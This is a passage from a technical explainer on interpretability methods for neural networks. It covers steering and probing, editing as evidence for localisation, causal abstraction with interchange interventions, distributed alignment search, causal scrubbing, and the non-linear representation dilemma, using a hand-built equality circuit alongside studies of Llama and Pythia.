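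Of 81 components that the main neurons could reach, 68 reliably followed such a line, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the team could test also fitted this description. The line is a better explanation than "a backup takes over" because it predicts the effect of a partial change. However, the evidence comes mainly from one kind of judgement at one position in the prompt.

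*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports experiments on Pythia-410M that fit the idea of a graded response. As researchers removed ten heads one at a time, the backup response grew and the opposing heads weakened. But cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the selected backups did not reproduce the backup response, so at least in this model, the response must also depend on other routes.

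### Directions that predict but do not steer

A probe may find a direction that predicts a failure even if pushing the activations the other way doesn't reliably correct it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this with medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 questions, and none produced a reliable improvement. The probe's confidence on a question had no correlation with the effect of steering on it (−0.002). The same code successfully steered refusals, so a programming error probably doesn't explain the result.

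Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions did not lower it, so unlike the spare unit D, the direction was not idle. About 88 per cent of it overlapped with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers. Liu concludes that the signal is mixed up with the computation that answers the question, so changing one disturbs the other.

Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards a continent raised the target probability by 0.77, while steering it towards odd or even numbers typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. The direction for continents lined up with the model's output scores, unlike the directions for odd and even. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*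 (2026) reports that steering also tends to work better when the activations for the two kinds of answer are further apart. Decodability is therefore some guide to whether steering will work, though an unreliable one.

Researchers can also sometimes steer a model with a vector they cannot decode. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that steered models to the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, even though the standard method of translating activations into words produced nonsense. The researchers also trained a more flexible probe for ten such cases, and five remained unreadable by every method they tried.

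Even when steering works, the label on the vector may be wrong, because many directions can change behaviour. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. They compared it with control directions at strengths that disturbed the model's answers to neutral prompts equally. The vector had a larger effect than any of the 320 random directions. For a stricter control, they rebuilt the vector 320 times after randomly reversing some of the paired examples, and four of these versions had a larger effect than the original. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so they were poor examples of unrelated vectors. Luo and colleagues recommend that researchers report how similar their controls are to the vector under test, because random directions are easy to beat and a loss to a near-copy is only weak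 evidence against the vector.

### Where a model can be edited

Changing a behaviour by editing one part of a system is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there. On the equality circuit's first input, flipping B1, B2, C or any one of the four inputs changes the output from 1 to 0. Since all seven edits work, the success of one can't show that the answer is stored at the place edited.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem in a language model with 1,024 attention heads. Probes had identified 16 heads as the location of truthfulness. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made the model more truthful, while adding one at random heads usually had little effect. This apparently strong evidence for the probes' result weakened when the researchers used training to find the best edit at each location. With those edits,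 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 identified by probes, and about as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were just as effective, and none of the five had scored well with a probe.

A similar problem arises when locating facts in a model. Causal tracing corrupts a prompt with noise, then restores states one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) notes that researchers had shown by 2023 that the layer this method identifies is largely unrelated to the best layer for editing the fact. In the paper's own tests, the identified layer also depended on wording. Three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris led to layers 16, 12 and 20.

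How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing and editing in two models that write by filling in hidden words. In LLaDA, the layers that mattered most in tracing were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. Tracing finds where restoring a state recovers a fact, which need not be where a new value can override it, so it makes sense to test edits directly at several layers.

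Attempts to make models forget information raise the same doubt. A survey, *SoK* (2025), describes experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model removed knowledge just as well as changing the regions thought to hold it. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers can only compare localisation methods with each other. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this by fixing which weights will store certain information before the model is trained on it, so that each method can be checked against a known location.

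## Testing a causal model of the network

The claim that a network compares each pair and then compares the two answers is about several states and how they depend on one another, so an experiment showing that one component matters is not enough to test it. Researchers instead write the claim down as a causal model, work out what the model implies for many different interventions, and perform the matching interventions on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard use agreement between the model's implications and the network's results to explain what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

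### Intervening before or after translating

A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of others. The equality circuit is a causal model with seven variables. A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as variables and arithmetic steps as rules. Running a model means applying the rules in order until every variable has a value. Run(M, i) denotes the values that model M produces after an intervention i.

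Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the proposed algorithm (the high-level model). Comparing them takes two translations. One, τ, turns a complete list of the network's activations into values for the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i in a chosen set:

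τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

A researcher computes the left side by intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. The researcher then computes the right side by translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. The two results must match for every variable in H.

If the interventions only set the inputs, the equation covers only ordinary runs, which for the equality circuit are the sixteen rows of its table. Comparing outputs alone would be an even weaker test, because it would use only the last column. Other interventions produce combinations of values that no input produces, such as B2 being 0 when A3 and A4 are equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that when the equation also holds for these interventions, the two models agree on hypothetical statements as well as factual ones.

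Suppose someone proposes the original equality circuit as the algorithm of the rewired one, and matches B1 with the variable that has no arrow to the output. The proposal fits the record of every ordinary run, but its equation fails when someone intervenes on that variable, so it is wrong about a lawful dependency.

The result depends on the translation, and even the rewired circuit can pass if the translation mixes several variables. Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation that limits such mixing. Each high-level variable X gets its own group of low-level variables, Π_X, and no two groups overlap. A function π_X turns the group's values into a value of X. These functions make up the alignment map and determine both translations. τ applies each function to its group, and ω turns "set this group to these values" into "set X to the corresponding value". H is a constructive abstraction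 of L if the equation holds with these translations.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such alignment amounts to three operations on the network's variables:

- dropping the variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm
- grouping the remaining ones
- treating some different values of a group as the same

The last operation can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. In a well-known philosophical example, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly implies that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. Merging all the shades into "red" gives the right counterfactual.

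### A network that implements the equality circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example small enough to check by hand. The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. ReLU(n) is n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer computes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum, s, is |x₁ − x₂|. It is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. In the same way, t = h₃ + h₄ = |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s), s and t. The output layer multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up and applies ReLU once more:

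y = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t))

If s and t are both 0, y is 0. If both are 1, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If one is 0 and the other is 1, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. (The paper prints the last two weights without minus signs, but the network would then give the wrong answer when neither pair matches. The formula for a similar network in *Causal Abstraction* has the minus signs.)

The alignment map matches each input with its counterpart in the circuit. B1 corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together and is 1 if they are equal. B2 corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. C is 1 if y is 0 or less, so an output of 0 means "yes" and 0.01 means "no". Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

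Researchers also call activation patching an interchange intervention. The base is the input the network runs on, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement values. Here the base is (1, 1, 1, 0), the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the swap replaces h₁ and h₂.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
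| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We get the circuit's prediction by making the same swap in it. B1 changes from 1 to 0 and B2 stays at 0, so they are now equal and C becomes 1. The network's output moves from 0.01 to 0, which translates to 1, as predicted. Both original inputs have the answer "no", so the network could not have reached "yes" by repeating either answer. It had to compare the first pair of the source with the second pair of the base.

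A short argument covers all the other swaps. On ordinary inputs, s is 0 exactly when B1 is 1, and t is 0 exactly when B2 is 1. The output is 0 exactly when s and t are equal, whichever inputs they came from. So C is 1 exactly when B1 and B2 are equal, and the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, at least for activations that some input can produce. (The match can break down if someone writes in much larger values.)

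Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network by hand for a version of the task with three shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, so there are 81³, or 531,441, ways to choose a base input and two source inputs, one for each comparison. They confirmed with code that the network and the algorithm agree on all of these interchange interventions.

### Scoring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, and they usually have too many possible inputs for anyone to test every swap. Researchers therefore test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

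IIA = swaps after which the network gives the output that H predicts ÷ all swaps tested

If the base and the source are always the same input, swapping changes nothing, and IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Swaps between different inputs make IIA a test of counterfactuals. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

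IIA is only one way to score an approximate match. Suppose an algorithm is meant to add two whole numbers and round the sum down to a multiple of ten, but it rounds each number down before adding. Its answer is 10 too low when the last digits add up to ten or more, as they do for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and correct otherwise. So it is right 55 per cent of the time, with an average error of 4.5 and a largest error of 10. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow any of these measures, as long as researchers also specify how likely each intervention is. The choice matters when some errors are much more serious than others, because IIA counts them all equally.

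### Distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network, each variable of the circuit had its own neurons. Early tests of causal models assumed the same of trained networks, and searched for groups of neurons that could stand for each variable. But training doesn't require a network to keep its variables in separate neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden neurons:

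- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm stores the first input in V1 and the second in V2, and outputs yes if both are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting V1 to its source value makes the algorithm output yes. But setting h₁ to its source value makes the sum 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs no.

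The algorithm appears to fail, but only because each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. The weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating them back separates them:

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

Setting y₁ to its value from the source and rotating the result forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts. The negative result came from choosing neurons as the units to swap.

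In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds one by training. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of directions, k, that a variable may occupy. Let R be a table whose k columns are directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1. Multiplying a list of activations h by Rᵀ (R with its rows and columns exchanged) gives k scores, one for each direction, calculated in the same way as the refusal score. To swap the variable, the researcher replaces the base's k scores with the source's and leaves everything else about the base's activations alone:

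h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

The researcher then runs the rest of the network and compares its output with the one the algorithm predicts for the same swap. Training adjusts R to make the predicted output more likely, averaged over many pairs of inputs, while the network's weights and the algorithm's rules stay fixed. DAS therefore selects directions by what happens when their values change, whereas training a probe selects a direction that predicts a label.

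### What the rotation found in trained networks

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the equality task. The objects were random lists of numbers, and the network made no errors on objects that were not in its training data. They tried three algorithms that all solve the task but differ in what their intermediate variables hold. For comparison, they searched through groups of neighbouring neurons, and also tested the assignment of neurons closest to the rotation that DAS had learned. The table gives each method's best IIA for the first hidden layer.

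| What the intermediate variables hold | Search over neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation | Learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 64% | 60% | 99% |
| Which object comes first | 50% | 46% | 52% |

Someone who had tested only neurons would probably have rejected the equality circuit. The rotation shows that the network keeps separate answers for the two pairs, spread across shared neurons. In the second hidden layer the best score for the circuit was 67 per cent, and in the third it was close to chance. One explanation is that the network has begun to combine the two answers by then.

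The row for the first pair is compatible with the one above it, because an algorithm that stores only the first pair's answer and leaves the rest to the final step is a less detailed description of the same computation. The last row is a real alternative, because a network could carry the objects forward and compare them later, but this network doesn't seem to do so. The team also searched the directions that held the first pair's answer for a smaller set that held the first object's identity, and again found nothing better than chance.

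The same check gave a different result for BERT. The team had trained it to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't imply that they are not playing instruments. The algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first of the differing words implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". At layer 9, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent. But a smaller set of the directions for the relation between the words encoded the identity of the first word, with an IIA of 97 to 98 per cent. So the state identified as the relation between the words was apparently a record of the two words themselves.

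These scores are somewhat inflated because the team measured them on the same swaps it used to train the rotations and took the best of three attempts for each. DAS can also raise IIA in a network that has learned nothing. On networks with random weights, which answered the equality question at chance, it could not raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but it could when that layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input. A high score is therefore more convincing when the search has few directions to choose from, and when the score holds up on new swaps.

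### How Llama adds months

Researchers now use DAS on much larger models. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used it to find out how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" When the number to add is no more than one full cycle, the model answers 82 per cent of such questions correctly for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours. Previous work had found that the months form a circle in language models' activations, so a natural hypothesis is that the model starts at August and moves six places round the circle.

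The team began with an algorithm that has three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. Suppose the base question is "two months after April" and the source question is "six months after October". Replacing the base's starting month with the source's should make the model answer "December". The team looked for each variable at the last token of the question, before and after every step of every layer.

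Just before the second step of layer 18, swapping either the starting point or the number to add gave the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Immediately after that step, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the rate for swapping the resulting month reached 100 per cent. So the model seems to combine the two numbers at layer 18.

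This doesn't show whether the state after layer 18 holds "February" or the number 14, which the model could convert to February later. Both possibilities predict the same answer when the base and the source are questions about months. To distinguish between them, Feucht and colleagues copied states between questions about months and ordinary sums.

They first copied the state from "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model uses ordinary addition for both tasks, it should answer "February". For months, such predictions were correct about as often as the model's normal answers, and for all three kinds of question they were correct at least 40 per cent of the time. They then copied states from questions about months into sums. In more than 60 per cent of cases the model gave the sum, such as 14 for six months after August, and it never gave a month. This figure includes answers that were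 exactly 100 too high, such as 114, which may occur because the model doesn't need to keep track of hundreds when it counts months.

Two questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer "March", but copying their states produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month. For questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", copying the state still gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63 per cent of tests. In those cases, the model had added correctly but made an error when converting the sum to a month.

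The network does represent the months in a circle, but it doesn't seem to use that circle to add. Probes found the circle at the token that names the month. At the last token, where the addition happens, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. This is a good example of how a pattern read from activations can suggest the wrong algorithm.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the relevant step of layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in that step to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The evidence for a shared addition mechanism is strong because it comes from several kinds of intervention, but the account of the algorithm is incomplete. The team did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February, and they studied only one model and only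 questions that count forwards.

### IIA checks only the output

The resulting month had an IIA of 100 per cent even though the state turned out to hold a number. This could happen because IIA compares only the final answers. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that the score uses the algorithm's variables and rules only for the answer they give after a swap.

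Muratore and Mathis asked whether researchers need to write an algorithm at all. In their method, a researcher lists the possible answers and states which one a swap should produce, without specifying how the model finds the right answer. For a multiple-choice question, the list contains the labels of the four options, and the rule is that the model's answer on the base input should move to the position of the source's answer. On a standard set of tests for locating variables, the method did about as well as training with answers from a full algorithm, given the same amount of data and training. A high IIA for one variable is thus good evidence that the swapped state controls the answer in the predicted way, but much weaker evidence that the model follows the researcher's proposed steps. Swapping several variables, separately and together, provides more evidence about those steps because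 fewer algorithms predict all the results.

Even then, IIA can't detect a made-up variable that has no effect on the output. Suppose someone adds a variable E to the equality circuit, with the rule E = same(A1, A3) and no arrow to C, and matches it with a neuron that is always 0. Swapping that neuron never changes the network's output, and swapping E never changes the circuit's, so IIA is perfect. The match fails the full definition of constructive abstraction, because E is 1 on some inputs and 0 on others, and no function can recover both values from a neuron that is always 0.

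Checking the intermediate variables as well as the output would catch this mistake, but researchers would then have to say which activations correspond to which values instead of just swapping activations. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter form of constructive abstraction, in which each of the algorithm's rules must also correspond to a particular part of the network that does the same job. In the hand-built equality network, the first hidden layer carries out the rules for B1 and B2, and the remaining layers carry out the rule for C. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples of abstraction meet this condition.

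### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually tests a change that should alter the output in a predicted way. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which the AI safety organisation released in 2022, tests changes that should make no difference. A researcher proposes a simpler graph of the computation and matches its parts with parts of the network. The program then replaces as many activations as the proposal allows:

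- If a state matters only for the value of some variable, the program replaces it with the same state from a random input on which that variable has the same value.
- If a state doesn't matter, the program replaces it with the same state from any random input.

The program works backwards from the output and makes these replacements along every route at once. If the proposal is right, the network should perform as well as before. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), for example, scrubbing could replace the state for B1 with the state from (0, 0, 1, 0), since the first two values equal each other in both inputs. It would never use the state from (1, 0, 0, 0), where they differ, although an interchange intervention could.

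Because of this difference, some bad explanations pass scrubbing. Suppose someone claims that B1 and B2 each hold a complete copy of the four inputs, and that the output step computes the answer from these copies, using the one in B1 if they differ. Scrubbing may then replace a state only with one from an input that has the same four values, which is the same input, so nothing changes and the claim passes. An interchange intervention refutes it. If the claim were true, copying B1 from the source (1, 0, 1, 1) into the base (1, 1, 1, 0) would give the source's answer, 0. In the circuit, B1 and B2 are both 0 after the swap, so the output is 1.

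Scrubbing can also reject an explanation that passes an interchange test. Suppose a state holds the first pair's answer and a copy of A1, and feeds two later steps. The output is correct as long as both steps receive the same copy of A1, as they always do in ordinary runs. A researcher claims that only the answer matters. Swapping the whole state supports this claim because both steps receive the same replacement. But if the researcher has drawn the two routes separately, each route gets a different replacement under scrubbing. The copies of A1 then sometimes differ, and the output is wrong. Whether this should count against the explanation depends on whether it is meant to cover combinations that never occur in ordinary runs.

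Redwood Research first applied the method to a small network that checks whether brackets balance, testing three claims about how it works. Scrubbing according to the first and second claims preserved 88 per cent of the network's performance, and scrubbing according to the first and third preserved 84 per cent. Using all three preserved 72 per cent, so the account was roughly right but missed something. The team also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated text, such as predicting B after A if "A B" appeared earlier. Scrubbing according to a simple account of this behaviour preserved only 35 per cent of performance. Revising the account to let information travel by several additional routes raised the figure to 86 per cent.

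One of the method's authors later wrote that its main contribution was these negative results, which led the group to give up interpretability research within months. The author thought nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that an existing account of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under scrubbing. The Llama study covers a much larger model, but it explains only one step in answering one kind of question, so it doesn't yet answer the author's objection.

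## Limiting how the network is matched to the model

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found the equality circuit in their trained network only after distributed alignment search had rotated the activations. A rotation is a simple way to translate activations into an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the translation to be simple. If researchers may use any translation, the translation itself may make the network fit the algorithm. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

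### Putnam's rock

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) discusses the idea that the mind is a program and the brain is its hardware. The idea is interesting only if some objects run a given program and others don't. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Searle later made the similar claim, cited by Shagrir, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

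Putnam's programs are finite-state automata, machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows each one. A very simple automaton alternates between states A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof for an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because gravity and radiation from its surroundings keep changing it.
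2. Each of the seven minutes therefore has its own set of physical states, s₁ to s₇.
3. Let "A" mean being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let "B" mean being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Under these names, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

The same trick works for any other sequence, because Putnam assigns the names after the rock has done whatever it does.

Chalmers objects that an automaton's rules must support counterfactuals. Putnam has matched only a trace, the sequence of states in one run. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that is neither A nor B. An automaton may also have a rule that D follows C, even if a particular run never reaches C, and Putnam doesn't specify which states of the rock would count as C. Some critics object instead that "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" isn't a natural physical state, but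 Chalmers sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection.

Chalmers then shows that the requirement to support counterfactuals is still too easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can write the state with the clock at 2 and the dial at 1 as [2, 1]. With the dial at 1, we map the successive states [1, 1], [2, 1] and so on to A, B, A, B. C never occurs in this run, so we are free to map [1, 2] to C and [2, 2] to D. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D, as the rule requires. An object with a clock and a dial can therefore match every automaton of this kind, counterfactuals included, and Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both.

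His solution was to use automata whose states have several components. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, each component must then correspond to a part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. In the equality circuit, B1 and B2 would each need their own part. Constructive abstraction requires much the same of a network.

Bishop (2002) replied to Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He defended a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers had already granted that Putnam's rock reproduces a trace, so he and Bishop disagree about whether a trace is enough. A trace isn't enough to explain a network's output, because two equality circuits can produce identical records and still respond differently when someone sets B1.

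### How the rewired circuit can pass

Requiring separate parts helps only if researchers can't redraw the parts however they like. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with their rewired circuit, which computes the whole answer at once. Its two intermediate variables are D1 and D2:

- D1 = same(A1, A2)
- D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4))
- C = D2

Suppose a researcher translates the variables by setting B1 = D1 and B2 = same(D1, D2). D2 records whether the two pairs' answers agree, so D1 and D2 together determine the second pair's answer. B2 therefore has the right value on all sixteen inputs. The translation also works in reverse, with D1 = B1 and D2 = same(B1, B2).

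On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), D1 and D2 are both 1, which translates to B1 = 1 and B2 = 1. To test the original circuit, the researcher changes B1 to 0, leaves B2 at 1 and translates back. This sets D1 to 0 and D2 to same(0, 1), which is also 0. The output then falls to 0, as the original circuit predicts. Every other such test succeeds too.

The output changes only because translating back also overwrites D2. Setting D1 alone still has no effect. The translation now performs the last step of the algorithm, comparing B1 with B2 and writing the result where C will copy it.

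*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which translations avoid this kind of mixing. It considers a network whose variables are grouped into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. A translation preserves every constructive abstraction built on these blocks if it reversibly recodes the contents of each block and then, optionally, moves the recoded variables to new positions. Any other reversible translation breaks at least one of these abstractions. In the paper's example of a translation that mixes two blocks, fixing a variable at 0 becomes copying the current value of another variable. Similarly, in the rewired circuit, "set B1 to 0" changes D2 to a value that depends on the circuit's current state.

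The theorem takes the blocks as given, so a researcher can't use it to decide which blocks to start with. The rotation that revealed the equality circuit in a trained network also mixed neurons, and most researchers would count finding that circuit as a discovery. So some mixing has to be acceptable, but it's hard to say how much.

### Any algorithm on any capable network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how much goes wrong without a limit. In their setting, an alignment map turns the activations of a layer into another list of the same length, and can be run backwards. Researchers swap a variable's entries in that list and then translate back, as in distributed alignment search, but the map need not be a rotation. If any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

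1. Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activations would make the network clearly favour that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
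5. The network gives the correct answer on every ordinary input.

These conditions are easy for a large model to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that language models with random weights almost surely meet the second. The third can fail when a model has so many possible next words that some can't be the most likely under any activations, but earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

The equality task, with its sixteen inputs, is small enough to show why the proof works. Each input produces different activations in the layer that is supposed to hold B1. If the inputs are numbered from 1 to 16, the map can therefore translate the activations for input 7 into the pair (7, 7), where the first entry stands for B1 and the second for everything else. The first entry identifies the input, so it also determines the value of B1.

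Copying the first entry from input 3 gives (3, 7). No ordinary input has this pair, so the map's designer can choose which activations the pair translates back into. The pair is also enough to work out what the algorithm would output with B1 from input 3 and the rest from input 7. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give that output. Infinitely many do, because a small enough change to the activations won't alter an output that scores clearly higher than the others. The map can therefore assign a different unused activation pattern with the right output to each of the 240 mixed pairs, so the network will give the predicted output after every swap.

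The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to preserve information about earlier variables. It also covers infinite lists of inputs, because no numbered list can include every point on a continuous line.

In this construction the map is a lookup table for the algorithm. The network only has to have a different state for each input and be able to produce each answer. These states play the same role as the ever-changing states of Putnam's rock. The result is narrower than Putnam's because it applies only to networks that already solve the task. But with unrestricted maps, a perfect score for interchange interventions is no evidence about how the network solves the task.

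### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training could find it or that it would work on new swaps. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the equality experiment with three kinds of map. One used individual neurons, one rotated the activations, and one was a RevNet, a neural network whose steps can all be reversed. The network they tested had three hidden layers of 16 neurons each and was more than 99 per cent accurate.

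With rotations as the maps, the IIA for the equality circuit fell sharply in the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier results had suggested that the separate answers for the two pairs were no longer available late in the network, but that conclusion now appears to depend on the choice of map. In a network with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80 per cent, far above chance.

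The algorithm that stores only the first object's identity stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. This seems to conflict with the theorem, so the team looked for an assumption that the network violated. They checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. The RevNet scored no more than 55 per cent on its own training swaps when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99 per cent when there were only 1,000. The team concluded that a suitable map probably exists but is too complicated for a RevNet of that size.

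Measurements of the activations suggest why the limited map failed. The network brings inputs very close together if they have the same answers for both pairs. The smallest distance between examples with different answers was about twice the smallest distance between examples with the same answers at the input, about 19 times in the first hidden layer, and about 45 times in the third. The first object's identity is preserved only in tiny differences, which a map would have to magnify. The failure was therefore informative here, because it reflected how the network had organised its states.

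The team also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one in which John gave a drink to Mary. Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but RevNet maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, including those with 31 million and 70 million weights. When the models had random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. The two small models aligned less well after training, possibly because training had made their activations harder for the map to separate.

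Sutter and colleagues then followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. When the team tested the maps on names absent from the maps' training data, the RevNet failed on the untrained model but still aligned the trained one perfectly.

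The results for untrained models go beyond the theorem, because these models violate its fifth assumption. These results are possible because IIA usually measures swaps between different inputs. On ordinary prompts, an untrained model still gives its usual wrong answers, whichever map is used. Checking those answers first easily rules out such models, but it doesn't help when a network solves the task and the dispute is about how it does so.

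To study that case, the team trained networks to use a known algorithm. Let p, q and r record whether the first, second and third pairs in a list of six objects match. The expressions "(p and q) or (q and r)" and "q and (p or r)" always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. In a network that had learned to store the first expression's variables, rotations gave the first algorithm a perfect score in the relevant layer and the second about 75 per cent. In a network that had learned to store the second expression's variables, the first algorithm scored about 65 per cent. RevNets gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores in both networks, so those scores didn't show which algorithm each network had been trained to use.

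### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to go back to rotations. A rotation is a linear map, so each translated value is a weighted sum of the original activations. The weights must be the same for every input, so a linear map can't use the theorem's lookup table.

This restriction also rules out the translation that made the rewired circuit pass. In that test, D2 has to flip between 0 and 1 whenever B1 changes. Swapping one direction after a rotation makes the new value of D2 a weighted sum in which the old value never has a negative weight. If the source and D1 are fixed, raising the old value can't lower the new one, so the swap can't flip D2 as required.

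Restricting maps in this way makes sense if networks store information linearly. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each piece of information occupies its own direction, or small set of directions, in the activations. This is plausible partly because a later layer usually starts by computing a weighted sum, which makes a linear code easy to read. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) adds theoretical support by analysing how training produces such codes, and finds that in some settings a network's non-linear steps make only a small difference to the result.

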